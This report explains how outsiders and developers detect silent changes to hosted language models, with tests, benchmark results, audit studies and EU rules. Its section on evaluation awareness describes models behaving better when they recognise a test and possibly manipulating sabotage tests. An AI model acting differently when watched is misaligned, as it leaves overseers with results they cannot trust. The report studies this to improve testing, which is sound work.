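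In a made-up example, two texts from March match at 12 positions on average, two from June at 14, and one from each month at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. For an unchanged system, it would be close to zero. The shuffling in step 4 is called a permutation test and requires no assumption about how the texts vary.

The test had a median power of 77.4% in simulations with quantised models, whose weights are stored less precisely, and models with hidden watermarks. It also detected more than half the time that a model had been fine-tuned on code, using only the model's continuations of Wikipedia text, after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

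Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even allowing for two common levels of precision. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints, and its version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI's four endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The audit compared each endpoint with the published weights only once, so it is evidence that providers served altered models but does not show whether they changed them over time.

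*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers to mathematics and science questions from those given by OpenAI's own service. Passing the test would not have proved that the service was honest, because the test covers only the prompts sampled.

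### Tracking log-probabilities

Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These are much more informative than the sampled token. In the toy customer-service program, suppose an update lowers the probability of "look up the order" from 0.637 to 0.627. A tester who only counted how often the program chose it would need about 36,500 answers from each date to detect the fall reliably. The log-probability falls from −0.451 to −0.467, and if server noise typically moves each reading by 0.01, ten readings from each date are enough to detect the change.

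Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this idea:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. Repeat this, for example ten times for each date.
2. Average each candidate token's log-probability on each date. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
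3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Use a permutation test to find how often chance would produce a difference this large.

The prompt works even though it is unrelated to the change the tester is looking for, because fine-tuning, quantisation and similar changes usually affect weights throughout the model and so slightly alter the probabilities after almost any input. Longer prompts improved detection only a little.

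### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from the output text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts after which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

At low temperature, a tiny change to a model becomes visible if two tokens are tied for the highest score. Suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.9%. Without a tie, lowering the temperature hides the change, because the model picks the same leading token every time both before and after the update.

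Exact ties should be vanishingly rare, but computers round the scores, and server noise can tip a near-tie either way. The method has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Sample five of these border inputs 50 times each to record how often each token normally appears.
3. Later, sample each of the five prompts three more times.
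4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token and halve the total. Average the result over the five prompts.

After a change, the tie usually breaks and one token appears every time. But three answers can also agree by chance. With an unchanged two-way tie, the second and third answers each have a one in two chance of matching the first, so all three agree 25% of the time:

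chance that m answers agree = (1/2)ᵐ⁻¹

A tester who relied on one prompt would therefore get a false alarm in a quarter of tests. The chance that all five prompts each give three matching answers is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. In step 4, an even tie scores 0.5 when the three answers agree and 0.17 when they split two to one. An unchanged system therefore averages about 0.25, while a system whose ties have all broken scores at least 0.5.

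Real ties are often uneven, which makes agreement more common. If one token normally appears 80% of the time, three answers agree 52% of the time. The 50 reference samples help because they show how uneven each tie was.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 73% of them after trying up to 1,000 prompts. A border input for one model is rarely a border input for another, so the tester has to search again after a large change.

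### Cost and accuracy on TinyChange

The team that developed log-probability tracking also created TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered copies of open models, to compare methods. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 examples, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the weights of the rest. The first comparison used 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

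The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it reports a larger difference between an altered model and the original than between two samples from the original. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour, at the prices they used for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
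| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Chance could explain the small difference in AUC between the algebra questions and log-probability tracking, but not the difference in cost. Model equality testing did badly partly because the changes in TinyChange are much subtler than those the test was designed to detect, and because TinyChange includes no quantised or watermarked models. All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

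A later comparison covered nine models and a wider range of alterations. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year, while model equality testing at temperature zero cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Log-probability tracking still did slightly better than B3IT. The $2.20 covers a complete B3IT test of 15 requests every hour, but the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour, so collecting ten readings takes ten hours. Making ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is similar to the price of B3IT.

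Four researchers worked on both log-probability tracking and B3IT and also created the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test models were also much smaller than the ones most customers use.

### Changes found on real endpoints

A monitor that tests an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5% significance level will raise about 440 false alarms a year. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues set a strict rule when they used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

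They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives the totals for five of the ten providers, with each provider's observation time summed across its endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
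| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.9 |

At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes. If changes happened independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so these endpoints were probably steadier than most. But the rule could have missed smaller or more gradual changes. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Anyone can download a fixed copy of an open model's weights, but hosting companies can still change how they serve those weights.

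Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. If every prompt had an even tie, chance alone would produce about one alarm in that many tests. They therefore counted a change only if the score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. One of the eight matched a large change listed in Together AI's public changelog. The company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026.

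Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The two studies used different endpoints and different rules for what counts as a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more common.

A third system, Stability Monitor, is designed for repeated testing. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests every few hours, convert the answers into lists of numbers, and compare them with a baseline. They combine the results using e-values, which behave like a gambler's winnings from betting that the hosted model has changed. If the model hasn't changed and the odds are fair, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however many bets they make. A monitor that raises an alarm only at the equivalent of $20 can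 therefore test any number of times and keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. This guarantee is less secure when every new sample is compared with the same baseline, because an unusual baseline would distort all the comparisons.

In local trials, the monitor immediately detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation. It took 18 rounds to detect a fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

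### Why an alarm is hard to interpret

For most of the suspected changes, nobody outside the provider knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier alarms, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Without confirmed cases, no one can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the test missed.

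Hardware causes some alarms. After Stability Monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed. In November, the monitor had raised an alarm almost every time it tested DeepInfra's endpoint for the Kimi K2 model, but never for the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may vary all the time, perhaps because it sends requests to different kinds of machine, in which case it is unclear what would count as a change.

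Providers can also make these tests harder to run. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted them. B3IT needs a temperature near zero, which customers can't set for GPT-6 Astra. It also needs the first token the model generates, which two Amazon endpoints hid along with the rest of the model's reasoning. A provider could conceal a change by recognising a repeated request such as "x" and continuing to answer it with the old model, though a different prompt might reveal the change.

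All these methods would probably miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing error was sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, ten test requests would have had about an 8% chance of including a misrouted one. A one-letter prompt also would not reveal a fault in how the system handles images or long conversations.

The most sensitive tests are the least useful for judging whether a change matters. Both log-probability tracking and B3IT can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which few users would notice. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just a superficial difference in how the software converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Larger distances are only a rough guide to harm. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the Llama models on programming problems, the distance between two versions' texts explained only about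 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores.

To find out whether a change matters, a tester has to measure something users care about and decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable. Kaplan does this with equivalence tests, which look for evidence that any difference is smaller than a fixed limit. Suppose a customer can tolerate losing up to 3 points of accuracy, and a test finds a loss of 1 point. If the margin of error is 1.5 points, the true loss is probably below the limit. With a margin of 4 points, the true loss could be as large as 5. Neither loss differs significantly from zero, but only the first result is a good reason to keep using the system.

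## What developers, customers and regulators can monitor

Developers can measure a model from the start of training. Customers and regulators usually see only the deployed system's answers and whatever the developer publishes, so they need different measurements.

### Tests during training

A developer who tests only the finished model may discover a dangerous capability with no time to prepare for it. Testing checkpoints at fixed multiples of compute, such as every doubling, gives earlier warning. Post-training and new tools can add capabilities with little extra compute, so the developer also needs to test after those changes.

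Companies' safety policies also set intervals in months. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that it had not designed some tests to establish the policy's safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead.

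Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significant new risks. Anthropic has since revised the policy. In May 2026 it changed its approach to updates between reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

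Version 3.1's rule for new releases depends on capability, so a retrained model that flattered users more but was no more capable would not trigger it. Anthropic has also committed to reporting noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally in the next Risk Report, which could be six months away. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from near zero to over 60% in about that time.

Developers need a continuous score as well as a pass rate at each test, because the pass rate can stay at zero while a model improves. For multiple-choice questions, they can record the probability the model assigns to each option.

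Repeating a training run with different random seeds reduces the risk of missing a skill by chance. If a third of runs would acquire a skill, five runs have an 87% chance of revealing it at least once, compared with 33% for a single run. Developers can afford to repeat runs for small models and short fine-tuning, but not for pre-training a frontier model.

Internal measures can give earlier warning if researchers already know the mechanism, as Howe did for induction. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety tests are not robust against a deceptive model, but also warn that partial understanding of a network can create false confidence. It therefore makes sense to run more tests when an internal measure rises, but cancelling tests because it stays flat would be unwise.

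### Records of the training data

A developer can reverse model collapse only if it still has the human-written text and can identify it. A useful record for each document would include its source and date, whether a model wrote or rephrased it, which model did so, and which filters it passed. The model's name matters because hidden traits can pass between models that share a base model. For web pages, the developer may know only the source and date for certain, since detectors make too many mistakes to establish whether a model wrote a particular page.

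Developers can protect two sets of human-written text, one for training and one only for testing. Pages from before 2022 are the safest, but they contain nothing about later events. Developers therefore also need newer text whose origin they can check, such as writing they commission.

Developers could test rare knowledge separately by using their records to find facts that appear in only a few training documents, then asking every new model about those same facts. To detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%, they would need to ask each model roughly 385 questions if the questions differed between models, and probably about half as many if the questions were the same. They would also need separate tests for smaller languages.

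Developers can check whether a model's answers have become less varied by giving the same prompts to it and its predecessors, testing each model before and after post-training. This would help show whether the pre-training data caused any narrowing.

Deployed systems can also use data that was never in the training set. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out that an answer can be wrong because the system retrieved an outdated document or the wrong stored memory. Operators therefore need dated versions of the documents and memories as well, or a change in them could look like a change in the model.

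### Checks before and during release

Only one of the ten faulty changes in the companies' incident reports altered a model's weights. Developers therefore need to run a regression set, through the product that customers use, after every change to the system prompt, filters, routing, default settings or serving software. Changes can also interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. But a developer can test the combination it plans to release and, if the results are bad, remove changes one at a time.

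Test results can also depend on when the test runs. Abbas and colleagues note that a system near its computing limit may shorten its context, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a checking step. A regression set run only at quiet hours would miss these changes.

Customers know better than the provider which failures would break their product. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down the behaviour they require, group their tests by type of risk, and hold back an update if any group fails. The paper gives an example for a coding assistant.

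| Type of risk | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty database code | Run the code on test cases | More than 95% pass |
| Output other programs can't read | Check the format | 100% correct |
| Insecure code | Run standard security tests | No violations |

Such limits are hard to apply to systems that vary from run to run. If the assistant's true pass rate on database code is 97%, it will fail a 100-question version of the first test about 18% of the time. The security test can miss violations, because even if 100 answers contain none, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their own limits by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to set them reliably.

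Researchers tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, but answers that required a fixed format often changed. Sonnet 4 once wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspect an unannounced update, though with so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

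A customer can set better limits by estimating what failures cost. Abbas and colleagues value a system by the useful work it completes, minus the costs of computing, retries, human review and expected failures. They set fixed limits on severe harms that can't sensibly be priced. Suppose an update saves $0.002 per request but raises the share of requests that lead to a mistaken refund from 0.1% to 0.2%, at $50 each. The update adds $0.05 per request in expected losses, 25 times what it saves.

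Once an update has passed its tests, the provider can send it 1% of requests and compare the results with those of the old version. Both versions are in use at the same time, so holidays and news events affect them equally. If 2% of user ratings are normally negative, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes about 43,000 ratings of the new version's answers. A large service could probably collect these quickly. But a change in ratings should only prompt an investigation, since training on user ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

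Sorting written complaints by product, version, settings and date would help engineers to separate overlapping faults like those in Claude Code.

### An unannounced change, step by step

Suppose a travel company uses a hosted model to read emails and decide whether to pay a refund, refuse it or pass the email to staff. The company calls a dated snapshot of the model. Its regression set has 1,000 old emails with known right answers, 200 of which should go to staff. The provider then starts storing the model's weights at lower precision without announcing it.

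1. The provider runs its own regression set. The average score hardly changes, so it goes ahead.
2. It sends 1% of requests to the altered system. Users' ratings stay the same, because few of them use the model for decisions like these.
3. It switches over all requests. Within an hour, the travel company's automatic check of token probabilities raises an alarm. A second prompt confirms the change, and the provider's changelog doesn't mention one.
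4. The alarm triggers the company's full regression set.

| Emails | Right before | Right after | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (800) | 760 | 764 | 10 | 14 |
| Should go to staff (200) | 180 | 169 | 15 | 4 |
| All (1,000) | 940 | 933 | 25 | 18 |

Overall accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.3%. If nothing had changed, answers would be as likely to switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 18 would then happen about 36% of the time. Among emails that should go to staff, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would happen only about 2% of the time.

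The company decided in advance to accept a fall of at most three points in either group. The fall in the second group is 5.5 points, so the company switches to a backup model that has already passed the same tests. It then tries new prompts on the altered system and sends the failed examples to the provider, which can add similar cases to its own regression set.

The company could not have blocked this change, because the provider changed the model without changing its name. Testing can block a new version only when the customer chooses when to switch to it. The quick check could also have missed a different fault, such as one that affects only long emails. The company therefore needs to run the full set of tests regularly, even when the quick check raises no alarm.

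### When a model recognises a test

All these tests depend on a model behaving the same way with testers as with customers. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, perhaps because a scenario is implausibly neat or resembles a published benchmark. Training may have taught the model to answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, so a difference in behaviour need not mean that it is planning to deceive anyone.

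Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of test prompts, the measured rate is 8%. If an update raises recognition to 60%, the measured rate falls to 4%. The update seems to have halved the problem, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of real conversations.

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always meet its standard on sabotage by AI systems, because those systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. In Kaplan's 2026 experiments, harmful training changed answers to the self-interest questions that other models rated most test-like no more or less than it changed answers to the rest. This is mildly reassuring about his small models, but the ratings don't establish whether the tested models themselves recognised any questions as tests.

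Developers can reduce the problem by basing tests on real requests from users who have consented. They can also ask the model the same question with and without obvious signs of a test. If the answers differ systematically, the ordinary test results are probably too favourable.

### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much companies disclose after releasing a model. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions for developers on subjects such as version names, changelogs and safety tests. The nine developers averaged 44% of the maximum 37 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

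| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety test scores | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to run benchmarks under its terms of service | 3 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

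OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers use version names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 to call the models, and OpenAI does not state in the card which of these versions it tested. Only Anthropic names the version it tested, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

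A version's identifier can be tied more closely to the model's files. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code that is computed from the files and changes if they do. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so small differences between companies mean little. Scores reflect only what outsiders could confirm, so a company with a low score may still test its models well.

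Developers' terms of service can make independent testing risky. Cohere has the highest percentage score but prohibits benchmarking, and five other developers have broader clauses against competing products, which might also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, publish their methods and notify the provider.

They also propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change".

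| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new dangerous capability, or a large change in refusals | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter or routing rule | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

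The component trigger would help most with diagnosis, which outside tests can't provide. The other two triggers depend on limits that nobody has set. Providers could also tune their systems to the chosen tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and keeping some of them secret, but acknowledge that this would not remove the problem.

### How long an audit stays valid

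New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether a fairness audit of a hosted language model would still be accurate after a year.

Facchini asked models from five developers whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, with 25 repeats of each. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests. In all 16 runs on the main pitch, founders from elite universities received more money on average.

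Only one of the four models from 2025, a date-stamped GPT-4.1 snapshot, was still available by the same route a year later. Its preference for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the preference for elite universities was 0.38.

A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly in the stricter analysis, which treated the 36 founder names as the independent units and corrected for multiple tests. The evidence therefore indicates that the overall pattern changed, but is too weak to establish that the elite preference fell. The 2025 data also contain no record of which model answered. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two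 rounds of data, so another team should repeat the study.

The comparison of old models with their replacements shows that an auditor who looks only at funding amounts can report an improvement and miss a growing gap in who gets funded. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With the newer model, this gap was only about €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

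Facchini also read the public documents of six companies. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google announced in its changelog that, from 8 October 2026, requests for gemini-3.7-flash would go to gemini-3.8-flash. A customer who did not read the changelog could easily have missed this.

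Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and labelling every response with the version that produced it. Auditors also need to detect changes themselves, because no announcement explained the change in GPT-4.1. Another proposal is to audit several successive models together. In this study, that would have supported the claim that such models favour elite founders, but not a prediction of how strongly the next model would favour them.

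### What European law requires after a change

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and manage serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates.

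Abraham and Bucknall argue that these rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a developer must disclose a change or test again. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on training compute, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt or loosening a filter uses no training compute, yet either could change behaviour more than a short fine-tuning run.

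The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but these do not apply yet. They will require a company that offers such a system to monitor it throughout its life, even if another company controls the language model inside it. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model, so its supplier could change it without warning.

### The case against heavier duties

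Stricter rules would cost money and staff time. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers they propose because of compliance costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to make changes. Frequent deadlines can also make the tests worse, which is why Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval. Small companies would find the burden harder to bear.

Security fixes raise a stronger objection. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 describe filters that it would update regularly and retrain quickly when attackers found a way round them. If each update had to wait a week for a full evaluation, attackers would have another week to exploit the weakness. A detailed public notice could also help them find the next weakness.

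Many alarms would be for harmless changes. At the average rate in the log-probability study, a provider with 50 endpoints would have to explain about 45 suspected changes a year, and a more sensitive test would add many that no user would notice. Customers who received a notice for each change might stop reading the notices and miss an important one.

These are good reasons not to require a full evaluation before every change, but much weaker reasons not to keep a dated log, since logging a change need not delay it. Providers could give regulators the details of a security fix immediately and publish them once the danger had passed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI systems pose the same risks.
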